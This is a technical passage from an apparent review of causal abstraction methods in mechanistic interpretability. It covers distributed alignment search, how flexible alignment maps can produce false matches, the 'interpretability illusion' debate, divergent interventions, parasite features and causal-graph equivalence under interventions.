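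The theorem covers only interventions whose values come from runs on real inputs, including runs that already contain such an intervention. The proof depends on this limit because it works through a list of mixtures. If a researcher could set the first coordinate to any number, such as 2.5, no list would contain all the mixtures, and the proof does not show that a match would still hold.

Removing the limit would also cause problems for good explanations. When the first researcher changed only H₁ in the "P and Q" network, the hidden state became (0.60, 0.94), which is (0.88, 0.68) in the second researcher's coordinates. The second explanation doesn't assign values to these numbers. If we round both to 1, the explanation predicts an output of 1, but the network outputs 0.

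### What flexible maps find in practice

The theorem shows that a map exists, but training might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran distributed alignment search with three kinds of map: whole units, rotations, and small invertible neural networks, whose flexibility depends on their size. They scored each learned map on held-out interventions.

On the hierarchical equality task, rotations again could no longer find the equality variables by the third layer, while the flexible maps had close to 100% IIA in every layer. Someone using rotations would conclude that the variables are easiest to find early in the network, but flexible maps show no difference between layers. The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

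The theorem does not cover these untrained networks because they do not solve the task and because their inputs are continuous and so cannot be listed. But an interchange between different inputs produces a mixture, which the map can send to a hidden state that gives the right output, even if the network is wrong on ordinary inputs. IIA counts only runs with an intervention, so it leaves out those errors.

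The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the two-person task from the circuit studies. The algorithm's single variable records whether the person named first is the giver, in which case the answer is the second name. At the middle layer of untrained models of every size, flexible maps scored close to 100%. Flexible maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models after full training, although those models still could not do the task. These alignments were less accurate than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for a map to extract.

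In the largest model, which started to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training began. One-layer and two-layer maps reached that level only as training went on. Rotations approached that level only in the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

Another experiment used networks whose algorithm the experimenters had chosen. The task is to decide, given three pairs of objects, whether the objects in the second pair are equal and those in at least one other pair are too. One algorithm computes "first and second pairs equal" and "second and third pairs equal", and outputs true if either holds. The other computes "second pair equal" and "first or third pair equal", and outputs true if both hold. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the variables of the first algorithm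 in fixed groups of units, and another network to store those of the second. With rotations of the second layer, the right algorithm scored perfectly in both networks, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first network and about 65% in the second. With flexible maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks. The maps are probably the cause, since they do so well even on untrained networks, although each network may also support the other algorithm in some complicated form.

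### An algorithm that did not fit, and names the map had not seen

One result seems to contradict the theorem. On hierarchical equality, the algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% accuracy even with flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million random inputs, ten times over, and found no two with the same hidden state, which is evidence against the explanation that the network had discarded the object's identity.

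On the training interventions themselves, the flexible map never scored above 55% when there were 1.28 million of them, but it scored over 99% when there were only 1,000. The information was present, but the map was too small to use it for so many cases. Hidden states were also much closer together when the inputs had the same two equality values. In the third layer, the smallest distance between such states was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 between states whose equality values differed. To distinguish individual objects, a map must separate these very close states. The low score therefore reflects the size of the map as well as the network, and a larger map might raise it.

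A search can also fail for reasons unrelated to the network or the size of the map. In one of five further training runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Sutter and colleagues found no good alignment, although the model had learned the task. They suspect that the map's training went wrong. In another case, the training error barely moved for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly, so a researcher who stopped before the drop would have reported a failure.

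The other exception concerns the names in the two-person task. In the main experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with names the map had never seen, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained model, even with flexible maps. For the trained model, flexible maps still scored 100%, and rotations scored reasonably well.

The untrained model therefore matched only because the tests were weak. The match held for interventions on names used to train the maps and disappeared when the interventions included new names. This result refutes the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained, but a new map trained on all the names might still pass. A researcher would then need a third set of names to test it.

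### More interventions and more maps

We can describe an interchange in the algorithm's terms, as copying a variable from one input to another, or in the network's terms, as writing certain numbers into certain units. The map connects the two descriptions, so changing the map changes the physical intervention. In the XOR network, copying BOTH from (0, 0) into (1, 1) writes the hidden state (0, 1) under the map that places BOTH at g, and (5, 0) under the lookup map.

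Researchers test each explanation only with the interventions that its own map selects. Two explanations can therefore both score 100% without ever being tested on the same hidden state, and widening the map class does not make the test stricter, even though it lets researchers perform more physical interventions.

The earlier results still hold if we describe the family of interchanges in the algorithm's terms. Adding interchanges alone can then only remove maps from the set that passes, and widening the map class alone can only add them. Doing both can change the result in either direction. The table shows whether the BOTH algorithm passes for the XOR network, meaning that at least one map in the class matches every interchange in the family.

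| Map class | Copy from (0, 0) into (1, 1) only | That copy and its reverse | All sixteen interchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole units | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Invertible linear maps | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| All invertible maps | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Suppose an algorithm passes when a researcher allows only whole-unit alignments and tests a single interchange. It fails when the researcher adds the reverse interchange, even though linear maps are now allowed. If the researcher then tests all sixteen interchanges but allows every invertible map, the algorithm passes again.

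In the experiments, increasing the number of interventions from 1,000 to 1.28 million while keeping the flexible map the same size reduced a near-perfect match to one barely better than guessing. Replacing rotations with flexible maps, while keeping the interventions the same, eliminated a clear difference between two algorithms. Using both a larger test set and a better alignment method therefore does not necessarily make a test more demanding.

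The map class also affects whether a tie counts as degeneracy. If every invertible map is admissible, the theorem guarantees that all algorithms for the task survive every interchange. By the earlier definition, the tie is then degeneracy relative to the family of all interchanges. This is true even for the XOR network, where no unit or linear combination of units corresponds to BOTH. To avoid this result, a researcher has to restrict the maps or use a family that includes more than interchanges.

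### Which restrictions on maps can be justified

A restriction is circular if its only justification is that it lets the expected explanation pass. It is also circular if it assumes what the experiment is meant to discover, such as how the network encodes a variable. Researchers have proposed several restrictions, which differ in how well they avoid circularity.

Requiring the map to work on new inputs is the easiest restriction to defend. An explanation of the two-person task should hold for all names, so testing it on new ones assumes nothing about how the network stores them. Sutter and colleagues argue that generalisation should have a central role for this reason. But how much the test excludes depends on how far the new inputs differ from the training inputs. The flexible maps for untrained equality networks scored over 80% on unseen test inputs because those inputs were random samples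 of the same kind. In the experiment with two known algorithms, the flexible maps also passed on unseen interventions, for the wrong algorithm as well as the right one. Generalisation excludes maps that memorise their training cases, but a map that computes the algorithm's variable by a general rule will still pass, even if the network never computes that variable.

A stricter policy is not to train the map at all. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes the maps in advance by keeping some of the network's activations as they are and discarding the rest. A high IIA then can't be the result of a flexible map. But a method restricted to existing units would reject the correct explanation of the "P and Q" network, because that explanation needs a rotation.

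A penalty for complexity is a compromise between these policies. The lookup map shows the reason for one, since it already contains the algorithm's answers for all twelve mixtures. If the map does the computing, we shouldn't credit it to the network. But it is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same dispute about probes, small models trained to predict a property from a network's hidden states. A powerful probe can learn the property itself instead of revealing what the network represents. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring the length of the probe's description, but they never agreed on a solution. Complexity is also hard to measure. Even a rotation, which seems simple, has 294,528 adjustable numbers when applied to BERT's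 768 hidden coordinates.

Comparing trained and untrained networks is one way to limit how flexible the maps can be without assuming how trained networks encode anything. If a class of maps aligns an algorithm equally well with both, its success is not evidence of what training produced. On familiar names, the eight-layer maps fail this check, while rotations do better. On new names, flexible maps also pass, because they work only for the trained model. So which maps count as too flexible under this check depends on the interventions in the test.

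The most common restriction is that alignment maps must be linear. Researchers usually justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces, meaning directions or sets of directions in the space of hidden states. The hypothesis is also plausible because a typical layer begins by forming weighted sums of its inputs, so it can use linearly encoded information directly. However, later layers can decode more complicated forms, and studies of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, have found nonlinear encodings. A researcher who uses linear maps to find out how a variable is encoded is therefore already assuming that the encoding is linear.

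Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis for the two-person task because the scores for rotations followed the model's performance during training, but they say they cannot formalize this intuition. The networks with known algorithms give better support, since using rotations identified the right algorithm both times. But those networks were an easy case, because the experimenters had trained them to encode the variables in separate groups of units.

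Rotations can also produce matches with random structure. Geiger and colleagues tried distributed alignment search on untrained networks and found that IIA stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small but rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took the result for small networks as evidence that the method cannot create new behaviour from random structure. The result for large networks suggests that this depends on the width of the hidden layer, and language models have wide hidden layers. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove that linear maps, and under stricter conditions rotations, can match features that the network does not use.

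The last proposal uses knowledge of the subject matter to restrict the map, whatever the map's mathematical form. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper, argues that linguistic theory can supply explicit and falsifiable constraints on maps, with examples from the study of speech sounds and word structure. Linguists treat the difference between "p" and "b" as the same as that between "t" and "d", since in each pair only the second sound is voiced. A constraint might therefore require a voicing map trained on the first pair to work on the second. Such a constraint comes from evidence about human languages and predates the experiment, so nobody can adjust it to fit the network. But a language model need not organise sounds or words as linguists do. If no map that meets the constraint passes, the model may lack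 the variable, or may have it in a form that the theory does not describe.

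## Interventions that push a network outside its normal states

The lookup map for the XOR network got its perfect score by writing hidden states such as (5, 0), which no input produces. Rotations can also produce such states, even when they exchange values along a single direction. Researchers disagree about whether every intervention they can perform should count as evidence, or only those that leave the network in a state it could reach without intervention.

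### A false match along the diagonal

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a hidden state of two numbers. The first number is −1 or +1, depending on the input, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is 0 on every input, but the output would change if it were anything else. They call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

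Neither direction passes an interchange test by itself. Copying the first number from another run changes nothing downstream, and copying the second replaces 0 with 0. But a researcher can also exchange values along the diagonal, the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The rule for an exchange along a direction of length 1 is

new state = base state + (source's value along v − base's value along v) × v

If the base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), their values along the diagonal are −1/√2 and 1/√2. These differ by √2, and √2 × v is (1, 1), so the new state is (0, 1). Swapping the base and source turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). No input produces either state. The exchange has moved part of the difference in the first number, which the network ignores, into the second, which affects the output. If a positive second number favours one answer and a negative one favours the other, the output now changes with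 the source, as it would if the diagonal stored the input.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the two-person task. They searched the MLP in the model's eighth layer, among other places, for a direction that encodes which name comes first. This MLP expands 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a fixed function to each, and compresses the result back to 768, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output. Earlier circuit studies had found that it contributes little to the task.

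Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name each exchange removed. Copying all of the MLP block's activations from a sentence with the names in the opposite order widened the gap by 8%. Exchanging a single direction inside the block, found with distributed alignment search, removed 46.7% of the gap, but only 13.5% when they kept just the part of the direction that affects the block's output. In the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, a direction found in the same way removed 140.7% of the gap, and 127.5% after the same reduction. The large drop in the MLP is what one would expect if the exchange took its information from disconnected dimensions. Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions should exist in most MLPs between two components that communicate.

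### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, these results are ordinary facts about how networks distribute information across units. Much of their argument concerns a small network from the original paper, which has three hidden units and copies its input x to its output:

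h₁ = x,  h₂ = 0,  h₃ = x,  output = 2h₂ + h₃

The natural explanation places x at h₃. A rival explanation places x along the diagonal of h₁ and h₂ and computes its value as h₁ + h₂, which equals x on every input. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The table lists four states a researcher could create and the output each explanation predicts.

| State (h₁, h₂, h₃) | How to create it | Network's output | Diagonal predicts | h₃ predicts |
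|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | Exchange along the diagonal | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 5) | Copy h₃ | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| (5, 0, 1) | Copy h₁ | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| (3, −2, 5) | Exchange along another rotated axis | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Distributed alignment search would test the diagonal explanation only on the first row and the h₃ explanation only on the second, so both have an IIA of 100%. Each explanation fails the test used for the other. The third row counts against the diagonal explanation, and the fourth counts against the h₃ explanation.

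Which row seems the fairer test depends on how we describe the hidden state. If we describe it by its units, the third row may seem fairer, because some input gives each unit the value it has there, whereas no input gives h₂ the value −2 that it has in the fourth row. But we can also use three rotated coordinates: the diagonal, one that has no effect on the output, and one that is 0 on every input. In these coordinates, only the fourth row has all normal values. Exchanges of units favour h₃, and exchanges of rotated coordinates favour the diagonal. To prefer h₃, a researcher needs a reason to treat the units as the proper coordinates.

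Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this network. They argue that there is a reason to draw it in real models, because a rotation that made the false direction look natural would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. Wu and colleagues see the example as two valid abstractions. They add that aligning more of the hidden state could distinguish the two, but that complex models will probably still have several fully correct abstractions.

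Wu and colleagues also object to the test for illusions, which removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the output and checks whether the rest still works. For h₃, the remaining part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an exchange along it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. The test would therefore reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider obviously right.

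This figure depends on the length of the remaining part. The exchange rule assumes a direction of length 1, and Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining part to that length. A direct calculation shows that rescaling removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss larger. With the direction (0, 2, 1)/√5, the new state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The diagonal also gives 5 with rescaling. Without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is better than the result for h₃. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails to pick out h₃ here, but their explanation is incomplete. The network outputs a single number, so only one direction of the hidden state affects the output, and the test reduces every candidate to that direction. The test is more informative for the MLP in GPT-2, which outputs 768 numbers.

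Wu and colleagues' other main objection is that the effect is small. The exchange in the MLP changed GPT-2's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Their own searches reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after the same layer. They point out that the gap in scores can halve without any change in behaviour, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with effects of this size could together reverse the answer.

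Both points are reasonable, but a score of 4% would not have misled a researcher who relied on IIA. The disagreement was also small. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Later experiments found false matches with much higher scores.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

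The exchange along the diagonal is an extreme case of a common problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls hidden states "divergent" if they are outside the range that inputs produce, and proves that exchanging coordinates will create them in almost any network. Suppose the normal states fill a circle of radius r around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), we get (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the centre. Only boxes whose sides line up with the coordinate axes avoid this. The paper also found divergence in practice with three common methods, including distributed alignment search.

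Divergence can be harmless, for example when an intervention moves a state along a direction that doesn't affect what the next layer computes. The network may also use only the sign of a coordinate whose size varies with another variable. An exchange can then combine a size and a value of that variable that never normally occur together, but the sign stays the same, so the output does too.

The paper calls divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, which is a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs. It gives an example with a hidden state (a, b, c, d) that feeds three units:

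u₁ = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5),  u₂ = ReLU(b − 0.5),  u₃ = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network outputs class A if the sum of the units is positive, and class B otherwise. Each class has two normal states. To change the output from B to A, a researcher adds the difference between the two classes' average states, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State (a, b, c, d) | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
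| Normal A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Normal A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Normal B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Normal B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention works on both B states. On the first, it works only through u₃, which is 0 on every normal state, so we learn little from this success about how the network normally recognises class A.

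The paper then moves each shifted state to the nearest mixture of normal A states. The decision returns to B, which the paper treats as confirmation that divergence caused the original effect. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the nearest mixture in both cases, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is itself a state that no input produces. The network puts it in class B although it lies halfway between two A states. The check also reverses the second success, which went through u₁, a unit the network does use for class A.

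A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the network has a third option, C, whose score rises with both u₃ and a separate context value. When the context value is 0.5, the first shifted state leads to A, as the researcher intended. When it is 0.9, the same state leads to C, although none of the normal states leads to C at that value. A researcher who tested only at 0.5 would have recorded a success.

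Whether divergence does harm depends on what the researcher claims. A hidden pathway is an objection to the claim that the network normally uses the shifted direction, but not to the narrower claim that a certain shift turns B into A. The paper offers no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence. It shows that researchers can train an alignment to stay closer to normal states, with little or no loss of IIA in a 7-billion-parameter language model. However, it warns that a smaller divergence may still activate a hidden pathway.

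### Detecting a success that came through the wrong pathway

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether successful interventions are less trustworthy when they move the hidden state further from normal. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every prompt in the study, so they do not change the models' behaviour, but an intervention can activate them. Liu and Chen could then repeat an intervention with the pathways switched off to tell whether its success had depended on them.

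Liu and Chen scored each warning sign by the chance that it ranks a success through a planted pathway above a genuine one, where guessing scores 0.5. On a task in which the model continues a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from normal states scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so successes through the planted pathway tended to be closer to normal than genuine ones. They suggest this may be because a small shift can be enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

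Their own test limits each unit further downstream to its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on pathways that push individual units out of their normal range. On pathways that keep every unit within its range and produce only an abnormal combination, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations helped in some models, but no method worked reliably for the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

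Training an alignment made the problem worse. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with the more visible kind of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways, since the search finds whichever route to the predicted output is easiest. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2, a penalty for abnormal activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

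These pathways are artificial, so they do not show how often natural ones exist. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods relied on units outside their normal range. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that Liu and Chen had barred from using the main direction of variation and the direction an ordinary search had already found. On verb agreement, 49 of its 154 successes relied on such units. These 49 are only candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism. The low figure for standard methods is reassuring only about visible pathways, because in the modified models the same check caught 80% to 94% of the successes that used them, but at most 2.6% of those that used abnormal combinations.

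### Parasite features

A false match can occur without a dormant direction. *Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, begins with a thought experiment about an English language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. They add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour does not change. But exchanging values along a direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls the verb's number can make a feminine subject in the source sentence produce a plural verb in the base sentence. This can happen even though the model never uses gender to choose a verb's number.

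Nobody adds such a neuron to a real model, but a real model's hidden states separate inputs in many ways that are irrelevant to the task. Sutter and colleagues call a direction discriminative if it separates the hidden states of inputs that have some feature from those of inputs that lack it. They call it a steering direction if moving the state far enough along it controls some aspect of the output. A parasite feature is a match that an alignment map produces by joining a discriminative direction to a steering direction that operates independently of it.

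Their main theorem states when an invertible linear map can do this. The two directions must not be parallel, and the hidden states must satisfy

G / W > (M + S) / (2D)

where

- D is the discriminative threshold: states with the feature have values above D along the discriminative direction, and states without it have values below −D;
- W is the largest difference along that direction between two states of the same class;
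- S is the steering threshold: beyond S the output is what the algorithm gives when the feature is present, and beyond −S what it gives when the feature is absent;
- M is the largest distance of any state from zero along the steering direction;
- G is the smallest distance between any state and the nearer steering threshold.

The proof builds a map under which an exchange takes the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction, multiplies it by a constant m, and moves the base state by that amount along the steering direction. When the two inputs belong to different classes, the difference exceeds 2D, and the move must be at least M + S to carry every state past the far threshold. When they belong to the same class, the difference is at most W, and the move must be smaller than G so that no state crosses a threshold. A suitable m exists exactly when the inequality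 holds.

For example, suppose the gender value is between 0.95 and 1.05 for women and between −1.05 and −0.95 for men, so W = 0.1 and we can take D = 0.9. All the sentences have singular subjects, and their states lie between −3 and −2 along the direction that controls the verb. Suppose also that the verb is plural above 1 and singular below −1, so S = 1, M = 3 and G = 1. Then m can be anything between (M + S)/(2D), which is about 2.2, and G/W, which is 10. With m = 3, copying from a woman into a man moves the state by at least 5.7, so even a state at −3 ends at 2.7 or higher and the verb becomes plural. Copying from one man into another moves the state by at most 0.3, so the verb stays singular.

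Copying from one woman into another also leaves the verb singular, but an algorithm that gives women plural verbs predicts a plural. The proof treats an unchanged output as correct whenever the two inputs belong to the same class. That is right only if the network and the algorithm agree without intervention, which the stated conditions do not guarantee. If this agreement is added as a condition, the theorem covers algorithms that solve the network's own task. It does not strictly cover the gender example, although the same construction produces the false effect there.

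A rotation has less freedom, because it must read and write along the same direction and cannot magnify a difference. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations, but it requires D to be larger than M + S. In the example D is 0.9 and M + S is 4, so this theorem would not apply.

### Gender and verbs, carrying and sums

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to look for parasite features. Each map rotates the hidden state and then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. An intervention exchanges only the first of the two resulting coordinates.

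The first task was the gender example, in pythia-1b. The false algorithm continues "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". The maps were trained on 400 pairs of sentences, and exchanges between subjects of the same gender had to leave the model's verb preference unchanged. On new sentences, the exchanges strongly affected the verb, most of all in layer 4. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect in this model, but in GPT2-medium they did about as well as the more flexible maps. In both cases, exchanges in the best layer made the intended verb form roughly twelve times as likely relative to the other.

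The second task could more realistically mislead researchers, because the MIB benchmark had proposed its algorithm as a plausible account of how models add, whereas nobody would seriously propose the gender algorithm. Llama3.1-8b answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly. In 27 + 64, the ones digits sum to 11, so a 1 carries over to the tens and the answer is 91, while in 18 + 11 nothing carries. If the model stores the carry as a variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found an apparent one, with high accuracy at layer 20 on 1,000 new test cases.

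Sutter and colleagues then used the same carry signal to make the model add or subtract other amounts, and succeeded for every whole number from 1 to 9 with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition adds 7 to the answer whenever the ones digits carry. If the procedure can link the carry to any of these amounts, its success with 10 is poor evidence that the model itself links the carry to 10. The model may still have a carry variable in another form, and Sutter and colleagues allow that it could store the variable nonlinearly.

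### The interventions that exposed the false matches

Two further kinds of intervention provided the evidence that the matches were false. The scores alone could not show this, because the exchanges had the effects that the algorithms predicted.

The first was a sweep over the two-dimensional space that each map had found. For each point in the plane, Sutter and colleagues picked a random test prompt, moved its two coordinates to that point, and recorded how the output changed. In both tasks, the normal prompts formed two clusters separated along one diagonal, but the output changed only along the other diagonal, and both clusters lay in a region where it did not change. Moving a prompt from one cluster to the other therefore had no effect on the output, even though the explanation says it changes the variable's value. The sweep exposed a false match in the same way that copying h₁ alone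 did in the three-unit network. For comparison, they ran the sweep on genuine subject-verb agreement in number, where each cluster lay inside the region that produces its own verb form.

The most informative part of the sweep sets the pair of coordinates to a combination that other prompts produce, so it needs no extreme values. The original test missed the problem because it swapped only one of the two coordinates.

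In the second intervention, an ablation, Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional space from the addition model's hidden state and let the run continue. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points, so the loss was slightly larger than for a random space but still tiny. They conclude that the space is sufficient for controlling the answer but not necessary for addition. They could not run this check on the gender task because the model does not perform that task.

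They caution that other parts of a language model can compensate for an ablation, as q does for p in the XOR network, so a small loss of accuracy does not prove that the model did not use what was removed. The ablation result is therefore fairly weak evidence by itself. The sweep is better evidence, and the results for the numbers 1 to 9 support it.

Measuring the distance from normal states might not have helped, because the steering direction of a parasite feature can be active in normal use. An exchange may then produce a hidden state much like one the model reaches on different inputs without intervention. In the gender task, for example, the state after an exchange may resemble that of a sentence about several people. In Makelov and colleagues' illusion, by contrast, the activation along the dormant direction is always 0 on real inputs, so any movement along it is abnormal.

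### A subspace that seemed to hold arithmetic truth

An intervention can also work through something the model normally uses and still lead to the wrong explanation. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (2026), presented at ICML, reports that in arithmetic verification, distributed alignment search found a subspace in three language models that could steer their incorrect predictions towards correct ones. The models seemed to store the truth about the arithmetic there.

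The researchers then trained two probes on the subspace and tested them on new examples. The probe for the true answer did no better than chance, while the probe for the model's own prediction was always right. The researchers conclude that the subspace encodes the model's leaning towards an answer. When they prompted the models to reason step by step, the models gave better answers by bypassing the subspace.

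A model's prediction matches the truth whenever the model is right, so only examples where it makes mistakes can distinguish the two explanations. The held-out examples must have included many of these, since otherwise a probe could have guessed the truth fairly well from the prediction. The evidence that separated the explanations came from probing the model on ordinary inputs, not from intervening on it. Allowing a wider set of internal states could not have replaced those inputs. If both explanations predict that pushing the subspace towards "correct" makes the model answer "correct", repeating that push at different strengths won't show which explanation is true.

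### The cost of a narrow family and of a wide one

A researcher who permits only interventions that leave the network in a state some input produces can accept a wrong explanation. In the three-unit network, this restriction means copying the whole hidden layer at once. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the state becomes (5, 0, 5) and the output becomes 5. An explanation that places x at h₁ passes this test for every pair of inputs, although h₁ has no connection to the output. To discover that h₁ does nothing, the researcher has to give h₁ and h₃ different values, as in (5, 0, 1), and no input produces such a state. Almost any experiment that isolates one part of a network creates states that no input produces, so banning them completely would also rule out the sweep and the ablation that exposed the parasite features.

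Permitting every state creates a different problem. One explanation might place x at h₃, while another places it at h₂ and h₃ together and reads it as 2h₂ + h₃. The two agree on every input and after every exchange of units, because h₂ is always 0 in these cases. If the researcher sets h₂ to 1 while x is 1, the output is 3, as the second explanation predicts, whereas the first predicts 1. The test therefore favours the second explanation, but only by activating a unit that is inactive on every real input. The result is useful to someone who plans to steer the network, but it doesn't show how the network gets from x to its output in normal use, when the signal goes through h₃ alone.

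## How a tie between explanations is broken or proved unbreakable

A researcher's choice of which internal states to allow determines a reference family of interventions. If two explanations are tied, one intervention from that family can show that the tie was due to weak tests by separating them. Degeneracy is harder to establish because it means that no intervention in the family separates them. Even if a million interventions fail to do so, another might succeed, so the claim needs a proof that also covers untested interventions.

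Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, faced the same asymmetry with replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate part of a language model using features that are easier to label. They studied how large a replacement's error can become when someone rewords a sentence. Searching for bad cases gives a lower bound on the maximum error but can't rule out a worse case. For an upper bound they used a verifier, a program like the one Hadad and colleagues used to prove bounds. At layer 1 of GPT-2, it proved that one replacement's error stays below 1 for a typical test sentence. In later layers the proved bounds were higher and the search also found larger errors, so the replacements there were less accurate, and the higher bounds were not only a result of looseness in the verifier's estimates.

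A tie can likewise remain undecided, if nobody has found a separating intervention and nobody has proved that none exists.

### Causal graphs that share their variables

For causal graphs, there is a theorem that says exactly which ties a set of experiments can break. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes, has no loops, and leaves the equations open. Consider three graphs:

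- X → Y → Z
- X ← Y → Z
- X ← Y ← Z

In all three graphs, X and Z may be correlated, but they are independent among cases with the same value of Y. The graphs can produce the same set of joint distributions, so observation alone can't distinguish them.

Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, extend this comparison to experiments. An experiment sets some variables, called its targets, to values chosen independently of their usual causes, which removes every arrow into a target. A family of targets lists the experiments, with the empty set standing for observation. Two graphs are equivalent under the family if and only if they meet three conditions:

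- They connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring the arrows' directions.
- They have the same v-structures, which are places where two arrows meet at a variable and their sources are not connected to each other.
- For every set of targets in the family, they still connect the same pairs after we delete all arrows into the targets.

None of the three graphs has a v-structure, so only the connections matter. The table lists those that remain.

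| Graph | Observation | Set X | Set Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | X–Y, Y–Z | X–Y, Y–Z | Y–Z |
| X ← Y → Z | X–Y, Y–Z | Y–Z | X–Y, Y–Z |
| X ← Y ← Z | X–Y, Y–Z | Y–Z | X–Y |

The three graphs are tied under observation alone. Setting X distinguishes the first graph from the other two, but those two remain tied however often the researcher repeats the experiment. Setting Y separates all three, because only Z responds in the first graph, both X and Z in the second, and only X in the third.

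The theorem requires that each variable be free in at least one experiment. Suppose there are only two variables, X and Y, and a researcher sets X in every run. The graph Y → X then looks the same as a graph with no arrow, because setting X removes the arrow. Observation would have distinguished the two graphs, so a researcher can lose information by replacing observation with an intervention, though not by adding the intervention to the observations.

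The type of intervention can also matter. Yang, Katcoff and Uhler (2018), in *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions*, prove that with observational data, soft and hard interventions on the same targets give the same equivalence classes. Without observational data, the classes can differ. For example, one experiment on X and one on Y separate X → Y from Y → X if both interventions are hard. If both are soft, each variable's mechanism may differ between the two experiments, so any pair of results fits either graph.

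### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines proved in 2005 that about log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to find all the causal relations among N variables, and that in the worst case this many are necessary. The result assumes no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and it allows each experiment to set any number of variables at once. If each experiment may set only one variable, the number is N − 1, so eight variables require seven experiments instead of four.

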